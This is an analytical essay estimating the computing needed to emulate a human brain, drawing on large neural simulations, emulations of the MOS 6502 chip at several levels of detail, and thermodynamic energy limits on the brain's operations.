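In 2006, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. Each neuron had six compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels, and each synapse had three variables. The part of the machine they used had a nominal capacity of 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and one second of brain time took 5,942 seconds:

1.15 × 10^13 × 5,942 ÷ (2.2 × 10^7) = 3.1 × 10^9 FLOP per neuron per simulated second.

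For 86 billion neurons, that comes to nearly 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom note that synapses accounted for most of the load, and the neurons in Djurfeldt's simulation had only 500 synapses each. Scaling by synapses instead, to a brain with 10^14 of them, gives about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

The roadmap gives a much lower figure for this run, 0.5 MFLOPS (half a million FLOP/s) per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the machine's capacity by the number of neurons but did not multiply by the slowdown factor, so their figure is the capacity available per neuron while the simulation ran almost 6,000 times slower than real time. Multiplying it by the number of neurons in a human brain gives about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which a reader might mistake for the computing power needed for real-time emulation. The roadmap's figure of 0.3 MFLOPS per neuron for an earlier simulation of the cerebellum also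 leaves out the slowdown. That run was 4,500 times slower than real time, so it used about 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP per neuron per simulated second.

Djurfeldt's simulation also occupied much more computing capacity than its equations require. Each neuron had six Hodgkin-Huxley compartments and 500 synapses. Updating all of them every 0.1 milliseconds, at ten FLOPs per synapse, takes about 5.7 × 10^7 FLOPs per neuron per simulated second. The run occupied more than 50 times that computing capacity.

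Eugene Izhikevich's simulation of 2005 had 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, as many as a generous estimate of the human brain, but it ran on only 27 processors with a clock speed of 3 GHz. One simulated second took 50 days, or 4.3 million seconds. The roadmap lists no FLOP/s rating for this cluster, but it is possible to count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work:

27 × 3 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^6 = 3.5 × 10^17 cycles per simulated second.

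If the processors did one FLOP per cycle, a machine with a nominal capacity of 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s could have run the model in real time. Processors of that period could do more than one, so the nominal capacity was somewhat higher. The requirement is still hundreds of times lower than the one from Djurfeldt's run. Izhikevich used his own two-variable neuron model, and the total comes to only 350 cycles per synapse per simulated second, so the program can't have spent much time on synapses that had no spike to deliver.

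The 27 processors could not have held 10^15 synapses in memory, so Izhikevich connected the neurons at random and had the program regenerate each neuron's connections whenever it needed them. Sandberg and Bostrom call the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" for this reason. An emulation has to store its connections because they must match those in a particular person's brain.

### The recent runs

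The most detailed of the recent large simulations models the whole mouse cortex. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, using a simulator called Neulite. The model spans 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. He added that detailed simulations much smaller than this one often run thousands of times slower than real time.

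Other groups have simulated networks the size of a human brain by using simpler neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a network with the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses, run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

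The table separates full runs, scaling tests and projections. In a full run, the whole model produced activity. In a scaling test, researchers enlarge a standard network to see how well the software handles the larger size.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron type | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Kind of result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse cortex (Kuriyama and colleagues) | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 or less | Full run |
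| Human-sized brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neuron | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Full run |
| Macaque visual cortex (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Point neuron | 32 GPUs | 15 | Full run |
| Random network (Golosio and colleagues) | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Point neuron | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | Shown only in a graph | Scaling test |
| Cortex-sized random network (Golosio and colleagues) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point neuron | JUPITER | None | Projection |
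| Human-sized brain (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neuron | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported | Full run and scaling test |

A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. RIKEN, the institute that operates Fugaku, describes an earlier network of 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses as the world's first human-scale simulation.

The JUPITER entry is an estimate of how large a network would fit on JUPITER, the new supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. Golosio's team, which includes researchers from the centre, made the estimate by having four GPUs each build the share of the network that it would hold in a much larger machine. This tests memory and construction time without simulating any neurons firing. The result is evidence that a network with about as many neurons and synapses as the human cortex would fit,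 but it doesn't directly show how fast the network would run.

Feng's network did run, but its slowdown is unknown because the paper doesn't report how much brain time was simulated. The main part of the computation took about 2,900 seconds at a reported 2.4 × 10^16 operations per second, or about 7 × 10^19 operations in total. If each simulated second took 10^19 operations, as in the earlier example where every synapse is updated at every step, the run covered about seven seconds of brain time, a slowdown of around 400. If each took only 1.5 × 10^16, as in the more efficient version of that example, the run covered more than an hour and was faster than the brain. A network's size and a machine's operations per second therefore aren't enough to calculate how much computing an emulation needs.

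### What the runs imply for a human brain

Runs with a known capacity and slowdown can be compared on the same scale, and the table includes two more historical cases. In 2007, Frye, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues simulated 8 million simple neurons on 4,096 Blue Gene processors, running 10 times slower than real time. Another group later simulated 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, which had a nominal capacity of about 10^16 FLOP/s. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), each simulated second took 2,482 seconds to run.

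| Run | Capacity used per neuron, FLOP per simulated second | Per synapse | Human brain scaled by neurons, FLOP/s | Scaled by synapses, FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frye and colleagues, simple neurons | 1.4 × 10^7 | 2,200 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, six compartments | 3.1 × 10^9 | 6.2 × 10^6 | 2.7 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^20 |
| K computer, point neurons | 1.3 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^20 |
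| Mouse cortex, hundreds of compartments | 1.4 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |

The last two columns assume 8.6 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses.

More detailed neurons generally take more computing to simulate, but detail can't explain all the differences in the table. The K computer run used about a thousand times as much capacity per synapse as Frye's, although both had simple neurons. Some of that gap may come from time steps and firing rates, since Frye's network fired slowly and used one-millisecond steps. Frye's team had also carefully optimized their software, for example by packing all the spikes from one node to another into a single message, and the K computer had to synchronize 82,944 nodes.

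The mouse figure is probably the least suitable for scaling up. Fugaku has about 7.6 million processor cores, so the run had little more than one neuron per core. The Blue Brain Project used a similar arrangement in 2006, with about 10,000 detailed neurons on 8,000 processors. Spreading a model this thinly makes it faster but wastes capacity, since each core has little to calculate and still has to wait for the others. Arkhipov expects a whole macaque brain of 6 billion neurons to fit on Fugaku. If each neuron needed as much computing as in the mouse run, one simulated second would take about six hours, though it might take less because the cores would be used more fully.

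The two full GPU runs both needed roughly 20 GPU-seconds per billion synapses for each simulated second, even though one network has 2,000 times as many synapses as the other. The macaque model used 32 GPUs for 15 seconds per simulated second, or 480 GPU-seconds for 24.2 billion synapses. Lu's model used 14,012 GPUs for 65 seconds, or about 911,000 GPU-seconds for 47.8 trillion synapses. At that rate, simulating 10^14 synapses in real time would take about two million GPUs, if the software could keep that many busy.

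Converting this to FLOP/s gives a result that depends on the numerical precision assumed. The macaque run used V100 processors, which Carlsmith put at up to 10^14 FLOP/s each, so two million of them would provide up to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. But that rating is for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, a V100 peaks at about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and two million would provide about 3 × 10^19.

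Lu's timings can also be used to test the formula for how much computing time-driven programs need, which has a fixed part and a part that grows with the firing rate. The slowdown factor was 65 when neurons fired at an average of 7 Hz, 78.8 at 15 Hz and 118.8 at 30 Hz. A straight line through the first and last points has a fixed part of about 49 and rises by 2.3 for each hertz. It predicts 84 at 15 Hz, reasonably close to the measured 78.8. On this fit, about three quarters of the running time at 7 Hz did not depend on the firing rate, and the slowdown would still be around 50 at the 1 Hz or less that the energy evidence supports.

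### Capacity occupied and operations performed

For two of these runs, we can compare the operations performed with the hardware's peak capacity, and both used less than 2% of it. Feng and colleagues estimate that the mouse simulation ran at 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Its 145,728 nodes have a combined peak of about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so it used 1.8% of capacity. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on nodes with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1.1%.

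If the mouse estimate and the 32-second timing describe the same configuration, the program performed about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per neuron per simulated second. At that rate per neuron, a human brain would need about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, while the estimate based on machine capacity is 10^23 FLOP/s. Most of the difference between 10^23 and the theoretical counts therefore comes from idle hardware.

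By Izhikevich's count, 300 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments need 3.6 × 10^8 FLOPs per simulated second, about a seventieth of what the mouse program seems to have performed per neuron. The mouse neurons should need even less, because their "perisomatic" design puts active ion channels only at the cell body and leaves the dendrites passive. Either the program does much more arithmetic than its core equations require, or the estimate of 7.3 × 10^15 is too high.

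At an efficiency of 1% to 2%, a machine would need a peak speed 50 to 100 times the theoretical number of operations per second to run the simulation in real time. Colossus, the xAI cluster, has a peak speed about ten times the 10^19 FLOP/s in the worked example, but at that efficiency it would run the simulation five to ten times slower than the brain.

### Why memory and communication limit the runs

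Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the connections between processors, rather than raw processing power.

Each of its nodes can perform 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s and fetch about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second from its fast memory, so the processors can do about 15 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Delivering a spike to a synapse takes much more data than arithmetic. The program has to look up the synapse's target neuron, weight and delay, then do one addition. If that record takes 12 bytes, the processors could have done about 180 FLOPs while it arrived. A program that only delivered spikes would therefore use around half a percent of the machine's peak FLOP/s, even if the memory always ran at full speed. Memory is usually slower than that because the receiving neurons are scattered across it.

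Updating every synapse at every time step, which takes 10^18 updates per second in the worked example, would require moving far more data. If each update reads and rewrites one four-byte number, running in real time would mean moving 8 × 10^18 bytes per second. The fast memory on 18,432 LineShine nodes can move about 1.5 × 10^17 bytes per second, so memory transfers alone would make the simulation more than 50 times slower than real time. At ten FLOPs per update, the arithmetic alone would make it only 4.5 times slower.

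Event-driven synapses remove most of this traffic, but the machine still has to store every synapse. CerebroSim's whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2,700 terabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. Golosio's team used a similar amount per synapse, fitting 2.5 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU. Researchers can make up for a lack of FLOP/s by running a simulation more slowly, as Izhikevich did for 50 days, but this doesn't reduce the memory it needs.

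Several of the largest simulations saved memory by not storing synapses. Golosio and colleagues point out that the software behind Lu's human-sized runs does not store data on individual synapses. CerebroSim can regenerate synapses from a random-number formula, as Izhikevich's program did. In a test on 144 nodes, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method rules out learning, because it only works for synapses that never change, and it also rules out using measured wiring.

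Storage for a simple emulation may now be within reach, though. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a brain of spiking neurons with 10^15 connections would need 8,000 terabytes, and the 18,432 nodes that Feng's team used have about 10,600 terabytes. An emulation at the level of small molecules would need an estimated million terabytes, and no such machine has close to that much.

Communication between nodes is harder to fix by buying more hardware. The average message in CerebroSim was 357 bytes, which uses only about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth, because network links approach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Each node ran 16 copies of the program, and each copy had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average. A message takes about a microsecond to cross one link, so contacting the others one after another would take 19 milliseconds. A real-time simulation with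 steps of 0.1 milliseconds must finish all the work for a step, including communication, within that 0.1 milliseconds.

Feng and colleagues dealt with this by grouping messages that were going in the same direction and passing them along in stages. They also made use of the time a spike takes to travel down an axon, which in their model averaged about 76 time steps between processes. The program can send a spike early and do other calculations while it is on its way, as long as it arrives before the receiving neuron needs it. These methods improved overall performance by 59% to 262% over standard communication software. But when the researchers ran a half-sized brain on all 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71%, because there was too little calculation left to do while messages were in transit.

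Simulating a real brain may require less communication between processors than simulating a random network. In Golosio's scaling test, any neuron could connect to any other, so nearly every GPU had to receive data from nearly every other one. In the cortex, many connections reach only a few hundred micrometres, and only a limited fraction of neurons send axons to distant areas. Software that placed neighbouring neurons on the same processor could avoid much of the traffic. Golosio's team leaves this placement to the user for now, and working it out for a whole brain would be difficult.

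### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are built to compute only when spikes arrive, so parts of the chip with no spikes to process can stay nearly idle. They usually keep each synapse's data next to the circuits that use it, so they don't have to fetch it from a separate memory for each spike. This design is meant to reduce the waste that leaves ordinary supercomputers running at 1% to 2% of their peak speed. The chips must still process the same number of synaptic events, and an emulation may still need a more detailed model.

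FLOP/s is also a poor measure of the computing these chips do, since many of them update neurons with fixed circuits and simple integer arithmetic. A better comparison uses a measure that applies to both kinds of machine, such as synaptic events per second on the same network. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes how a model of a small patch of cortex with realistic density became a shared test for such comparisons. The model is too small to benefit from thousands of GPUs, so it is a good test of speed but is of little use for studying the communication problems of simulating a whole brain.

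Chips that keep memory close to their circuits have room for less of it. One chip design from 2003 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list had 256,000 neurons but only about a million synapses, or four per neuron. Intel's Hala Point, a much larger neuromorphic system announced in 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with at least a thousand in the brain. A brain with 10^14 synapses would need nearly 800 Hala Points, and spikes would again have to travel between machines. The circuits also suit integrate-and-fire neurons much better than Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, so the chips' advantage could largely disappear if an emulation needs detailed dendrites.

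### Brain-sized networks are not emulations

None of the brain-sized simulations has been an emulation, because nobody has measured the wiring an emulation would have to copy. Feng's model divides the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and takes the strength of the connections between them from MRI scans. Each block of cortex contains roughly 870,000 neurons, wired according to a generic circuit with randomly drawn synaptic weights. Even if the scans supplied a separate number for every possible pair of blocks, they would provide only 4 × 10^8 numbers to determine 10^14 synapses, or one for every 250,000 synapses.

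Feng and colleagues also left out long-term plasticity because they lacked evidence on how to set it across a whole brain, and they acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not appear to match real brain scans. The mouse model has much more detailed neurons, but it too lacks plasticity, along with neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a brain model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

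The measured figures are therefore for particular programs, and an emulation could need more or less computing. Better software could use some of the capacity that now sits idle, and real wiring might reduce communication. But measured synapses would have to be stored individually, and synapses that learn would have to be rewritten as well as read, which would add to the load on memory, where these machines already have the least spare capacity.

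## What it costs to simulate a known computer

The number of operations a brain performs and the amount of computing needed to emulate it are both uncertain. With an old computer chip, we can work out the number of operations from the manual, and people have measured the computing needed for emulation many times. The MOS 6502 is a good example because hobbyists and researchers have simulated it at several levels of detail. The Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game system used this chip or a close variant.

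A 6502 usually ran at one to two million clock cycles per second (1 to 2 MHz). Each instruction, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, takes two to seven cycles. The calculations below assume 1 MHz and an average of three cycles per instruction, so the chip executes about 330,000 instructions per second. Most published speeds give enough information to count the clock cycles used by the host, the machine running the simulation, but not its operations. A simple processor does about one operation per cycle, while one core of a modern PC can do several.

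### Following the manual

An instruction-level emulator stores the numbers held in the chip's registers and main memory, reads one instruction at a time, and changes the stored numbers as the chip's manual specifies for that instruction. It does not simulate the chip's transistors.

Hackaday's *a 150mhz 6502 co processor* (2016) describes an emulator of this kind, written in the machine language of a small ARM processor, that plugs into a 1980s BBC Micro. According to the project's page, *PiTubeDirect*, a Raspberry Pi Zero can now emulate a 6502 running at 274 MHz. The Pi Zero runs at 1 GHz, so it uses about 3.6 host cycles for each 6502 cycle, or 11 for each instruction. A user in the forum thread *65F02* reports about 247 MHz and mentions a 1.4 GHz Pi, which would mean about 17 host cycles for each instruction.

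Emulation takes extra work even when the host and the target are the same kind of chip. The program *6o6* runs an emulated 6502 on a real one. The real chip could execute each instruction directly, but the emulator has to fetch and decode it, and keep the emulated chip's state separate from the real chip's.

### Simulating the transistors

The Visual6502 project started from the physical chip instead of the manual. Its members dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring. They identified 3,510 switching transistors and inferred another 1,018 that hold wires at a high voltage by default. Marginal Revolution's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016) notes that the economist Robin Hanson expects people to create brain emulations in the same way.

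The resulting program treats each transistor as a switch and each wire as high, low or floating. Wojtowicz (2015) explains how it works in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*. When the clock signal changes, the program finds the affected wires and groups those connected through switched-on transistors. A group goes low if it touches ground, and high if it touches the power supply but not ground. The new values switch other transistors, which affect more wires, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. This takes 10 to 18 rounds for each change of the clock. A full clock cycle involves about 540 groups, most with one to three wires.

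Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran an optimised simulation of the Atari's 1 MHz chip at 1,000 clock cycles per second, so one second of the chip's operation took about 17 minutes. The simulation could start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, but ran too slowly for anyone to play them.

Other versions of the same model have run at very different speeds. The first browser version ran at one cycle per second, partly because it also drew an animation of the chip. Wojtowicz sped up a Java version from 900 to between 3,200 and 3,500 cycles per second. The C program *perfect6502* reached 1/150 of the original chip's speed on a fast processor from 2014, and 1/30 on a processor from 2020, according to a later description of the program.

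A program can also simulate logic gates, small groups of transistors that compute functions such as AND and OR. The 6502 has about 1,400 gates. NESdev Wiki's *6502* describes a version by Peter Monta that converts most of the chip to gates and storage elements but keeps a coarse model of voltages and currents for the rest. It ran at about 4,000 cycles per second on a PC, hardly faster than Wojtowicz's transistor simulation. A gate-only model would probably need less computation.

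None of these programs follows the voltages continuously, as the circuit simulator SPICE does. No timing of a whole 6502 in SPICE seems to have been published, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the simulation has 4,500 transistors and a time step of one nanosecond, which gives 1,000 steps per clock cycle. If each transistor takes 300 operations per step, one clock cycle takes

4,500 × 1,000 × 300 = 1.35 × 10^9 operations.

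The 300 is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Level and program | Host clock | Host cycles per 6502 clock cycle | Per instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, PiTubeDirect | 1 GHz | 3.6 | 11 |
| Mostly gates, Monta's model | 3 GHz (assumed) | 750,000 | 2.3 million |
| Transistor switches, perfect6502 in 2020 | 4 GHz (assumed) | 120,000 | 360,000 |
| Transistor switches, Wojtowicz | 2.6 GHz | 740,000 to 810,000 | 2.2 to 2.4 million |
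| Transistor switches, Jonas and Kording | 3 GHz (assumed) | 3 million | 9 million |
| Analogue circuit | Estimate, in operations | 1.4 billion | 4 billion |

To simulate a 1 MHz chip in real time, a host computer would need about 4 million cycles per second at the instruction level, between 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 at the transistor level, and perhaps 10^15 operations per second at the analogue level. These figures span more than eight orders of magnitude, even though engineers understand this chip completely and nobody disputes how many instructions it executes.

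### When the cheap level is good enough

Emulating a computer at the instruction level is enough to run most software. Wojtowicz notes that some old programs relied on exact timing or undocumented hardware features, so emulators need special code to run them. Monta's model passed a test of every official instruction but failed on 16 unsupported ones, which make the real chip behave in an essentially analogue way.

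Even in these cases, an analogue simulation of part of the chip may be enough. In the forum discussion *Transistor level emulation*, one participant suggests finding the situations where analogue detail would help and simulating only the relevant part of the circuit. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise allow that a brain emulation might use different levels of detail in different places.

Emulating a game console accurately can take much more computing than emulating it roughly, even without simulating its transistors. According to Ars Technica's *"Super ZSNES" is a stab at a modern SNES emulator* (2026), the 1990s emulator ZSNES could run some Super Nintendo games at full speed on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The creator of bsnes, an emulator that aims to reproduce the console exactly, wrote in Ars Technica's *Accuracy takes power* (2011) that accurate emulation may need a processor of up to 3 GHz. That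 is about 13 times the clock speed, and the difference in computing is larger because newer processors do more per cycle.

The extra computing goes into details that many players would never notice. According to an extract in Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator*, the spinning triangles at the start of a Zelda game finish turning too soon in ZSNES because it runs the console's processor over 40% too fast. Emulators of the older Nintendo console, whose processor is a variant of the 6502, vary even more in the processor speed they need. To play the same games, Nesticle needed a PC of about 25 MHz, Nestopia 800 MHz and Nintendulator 1.6 GHz, a 64-fold range.

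### The same chip on different hosts

Monta's model also ran on an FPGA, a chip whose internal connections a user can rearrange to form a new circuit. The model reached 1 MHz, the speed of the original 6502, with the FPGA's clock at about 50 MHz. The FPGA therefore needed roughly 50 clock cycles for each 6502 cycle, while the PC needed about 750,000 for the same design. The FPGA needed fewer because it can update thousands of parts of the circuit at once, while the PC updates only a few at a time.

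A physical copy of a chip needs no simulation, but it can run more slowly than the original. The MOnSter 6502, a much larger replica of the chip, runs at about 1/20 of the original speed because its bigger circuit takes longer to charge and discharge. It is still faster than perfect6502.

The result also depends on how the host's work is measured. According to the NESdev Wiki, an early C version ran a thousand times slower than the original chip on a computer "perhaps two million times faster". Multiplying the two gives two billion units of host capacity for each unit of 6502 work, while counting clock cycles on a 3 GHz host gives only three million. The larger figure presumably includes all of the PC's parallel capacity, most of which this program left unused. The brain simulations on supercomputers had the same gap between the capacity they occupied and the arithmetic they performed.

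### A person doing a calculator's job

We can also reverse the comparison by putting numbers on Carlsmith's example of multiplication. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers with pen and paper completes about 0.002 multiplications per second, or one every 500 seconds. At 10^14 synaptic events per second, each multiplication takes

10^14 × 500 = 5 × 10^16 synaptic events.

A 6502 can do it in roughly three milliseconds by shifting and adding binary numbers, which takes about a thousand instructions. Even a PC simulating every transistor of the 6502 at Wojtowicz's speed would finish in about a second.

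| How the multiplication is done | Work per multiplication |
| --- | --- |
| A 6502 runs a multiplication program | About 10^3 instructions |
| A PC simulates the 6502's transistors while it does so | About 2 × 10^9 host cycles |
| A person uses pen and paper | 5 × 10^16 synaptic events |
| A computer emulates that person, updating every synapse at every 0.1 ms step | 5 × 10^21 FLOPs |

A pocket calculator needs far fewer operations than the 5 × 10^16 events in the third row. Most of those events have nothing to do with arithmetic, since the person is also seeing the page, moving a hand and staying upright. Even if only one event in a million contributed to the answer, the person would still use 50 million times as many events as the 6502 uses instructions.

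Long multiplication is an extreme case, because human brains are very bad at it. The gap could be much smaller for recognising a face or walking over rough ground, where evolution has had far longer to produce efficient methods. We therefore can't apply the same ratio to everything a brain does.

In both directions, most of the computing goes into making one kind of machine do what another does naturally. The amount an emulation needs therefore depends on the host and the chosen level of detail, as well as on the thing being emulated. A PC needs a trillion cycles to simulate one second of activity in the 6502's transistors, but the 6502 doesn't perform a trillion operations per second. Likewise, if a brain emulation needs 10^19 FLOP/s on a digital computer, it doesn't follow that the brain itself performs 10^19 operations per second.

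### Designed machines and evolved brains

An obvious objection to comparing brains with computers is that engineers design computers so that programmers can rely on the manual and ignore the electronics. A logic gate restores a slightly wrong voltage to a clear high or low, and the clock gives signals time to settle before anything depends on them. Engineers create this scale separation on purpose, but nothing comparable pushed evolution toward it. If some odd electrical or chemical effect in a neuron helped an animal survive, natural selection could have kept it, however hard it made the brain to simulate.

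Artificial evolution can produce circuits that depend on effects missing from their logic diagrams. A MetaFilter comment on Jonas and Kording's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016) contrasts human design with circuits evolved on FPGAs. A human designer would normally tell two tones apart by counting with a clock, but in the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that did it without one. Some of its parts had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked worse without them. An emulator based on the FPGA's logic diagram would have left out whatever these parts were doing.

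Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, partly because the two came about so differently. They add that neurons are noisy and vary widely in type, while the 6502's transistors are deterministic and nearly all alike. The figure of 11 host cycles per instruction is therefore not evidence that a brain has a level of description that takes as little computing to simulate.

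Noise also creates selection pressure for some scale separation. A brain has to keep working even though synapses release transmitter unreliably, molecules wear out and get replaced, and body temperature changes, so it can't depend on the exact position of every molecule. Spikes resemble logic signals in that the axon regenerates them to nearly full size as they travel. An emulation can therefore probably ignore the finest details, but these facts don't establish whether it can also ignore ion channels or the chemistry of synapses.

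Even if brains can be simulated at a level that takes less computing, researchers would have to find that level without a description of the brain's design. Jonas and Kording tested this on the 6502 processor by applying standard neuroscience methods to a complete record of its activity. When they forced transistors on one at a time, 1,560 of them stopped all three games from starting and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 do general jobs such as adding, so a researcher who called one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be mistaken. None of the methods revealed how the processor is organised, which someone would need to know to write an instruction-level emulator.

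Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation doesn't require this kind of understanding, only the parts, their connections and the local rules for how they change. The 6502 example supports this, since simulating the chip's transistors was enough to run the games without the manual. But that simulation took at least 30,000 times as many host cycles per instruction as PiTubeDirect. Researchers who scanned a brain and knew how its parts behave could likewise be able to run it but unable to find the description that would let it run with much less computing.

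The objection therefore weakens the comparison only as a reason to expect that emulating a brain takes little computing. It doesn't affect the multiplication example, which doesn't depend on how brains are built, or the finding that the same target can need very different amounts of computing on different hosts. If evolution did leave important functions dependent on fine physical detail, the gap between the brain's event count and the number of operations needed to emulate it would be even larger.

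## Energy limits on the brain's own operations

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and every step that destroys information uses at least a certain minimum amount of energy. Dividing the brain's power by that minimum gives an upper limit on how many of these steps it can take per second, however its neurons work.

### The cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out this minimum in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a machine resets it to 0. The cell could have been in either of two states before the reset, but only one afterwards. Its entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in, has therefore fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at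 least as much. At an absolute temperature T, the machine has to release heat of at least

E = kT ln 2.

Landauer's principle applies to any step that makes earlier information unrecoverable. A program that adds 4 and 5 and keeps only the 9 has lost information, because 2 and 7 would have given the same result.

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit,

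and 20 watts allows at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22. He uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is correct at about −137 °C but too low at body temperature.

Even the limit of 7 × 10^21 erasures per second is too high, because much of the brain's energy never reaches the processes that could do computing. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) summarises an audit by William Levy and Victoria Calvert, in which 17 watts of glucose provide only 6.19 watts of ATP. That would allow about 2 × 10^21 erasures per second. The calculation is also rough. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) notes that Landauer's formula covers a simple case, and Wolpert thought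 a rigorous version for the brain would take a large research project.

### What nerve signals use

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from the energy a nerve signal actually uses, which is far above the physical minimum. Many axons have a fatty sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. Merkle estimated a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads for one gap and the sheathed stretch next to it, and an effective voltage of 0.11 volts:

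½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.

"Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain" (Merkle, 1989) puts the brain's power at 25 watts and rounds it down to 10, since much of it does no useful computing. A nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to jump from one gap in a nerve fiber's insulation to the next, so 10 watts allows at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

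To convert jumps into synaptic events, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time, a signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in a row and travels roughly 100 millimetres. That gives one synapse per millimetre, or one per jump. Merkle combined this with other estimates and concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

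The spacing Merkle assumes between synapses is the weakest part of his calculation. He bases it on the synapses a signal crosses one after another, but an axon also branches and reaches thousands of cells in parallel. A cortical neuron has about 100 millimetres of local axon, so its synapses are probably tens of micrometres apart. Closer spacing would raise the operation count, but these local branches have no sheath, and Merkle acknowledges that unsheathed axons use more energy, which would lower it.

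A calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, which Sandberg reports, avoids the spacing problem. Meier allowed 10^-10 joules for each spike and 10^-14 joules for each synaptic event. With 10^11 spikes and 10^15 synaptic events per second, spikes and synaptic events use 10 watts each, which accounts for the brain's entire 20 watts. A synaptic event would then use over three million times Landauer's minimum.

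*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives a much higher estimate for the cortex, 1.2 × 10^21 elementary operations per second. The paper suggests that a single proton tunnelling between sites inside an ion channel could count as one operation. But the estimate assumes that every operation uses only Landauer's minimum energy, and the known energy use of spikes and synapses doesn't support that assumption.

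### Carlsmith's limit method

Carlsmith uses Landauer's principle to look for an upper bound on task-matching compute, an approach he calls the limit method. For a digital computer, bit erasures are easy to convert into FLOPs. A standard FLOP takes two n-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least n bits unless the computer saves an input. Real circuits erase more. An efficient digital multiplier erases about 8n² bits, including its intermediate results, and ordinary chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches.

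The table shows how many 8-bit multiplications per second a computer could do at 310 kelvin on 20 watts.

| What the computer erases | Bits per multiplication | Maximum per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One input's worth of information | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Intermediate results in an efficient design | 512 | 1 × 10^19 |
| One bit for each of 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

These limits apply to a computer with the brain's power supply. To say anything about the brain, Carlsmith needs two assumptions:

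- the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average;
- one FLOP is enough to capture what matters about that operation.

If both are true, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks.

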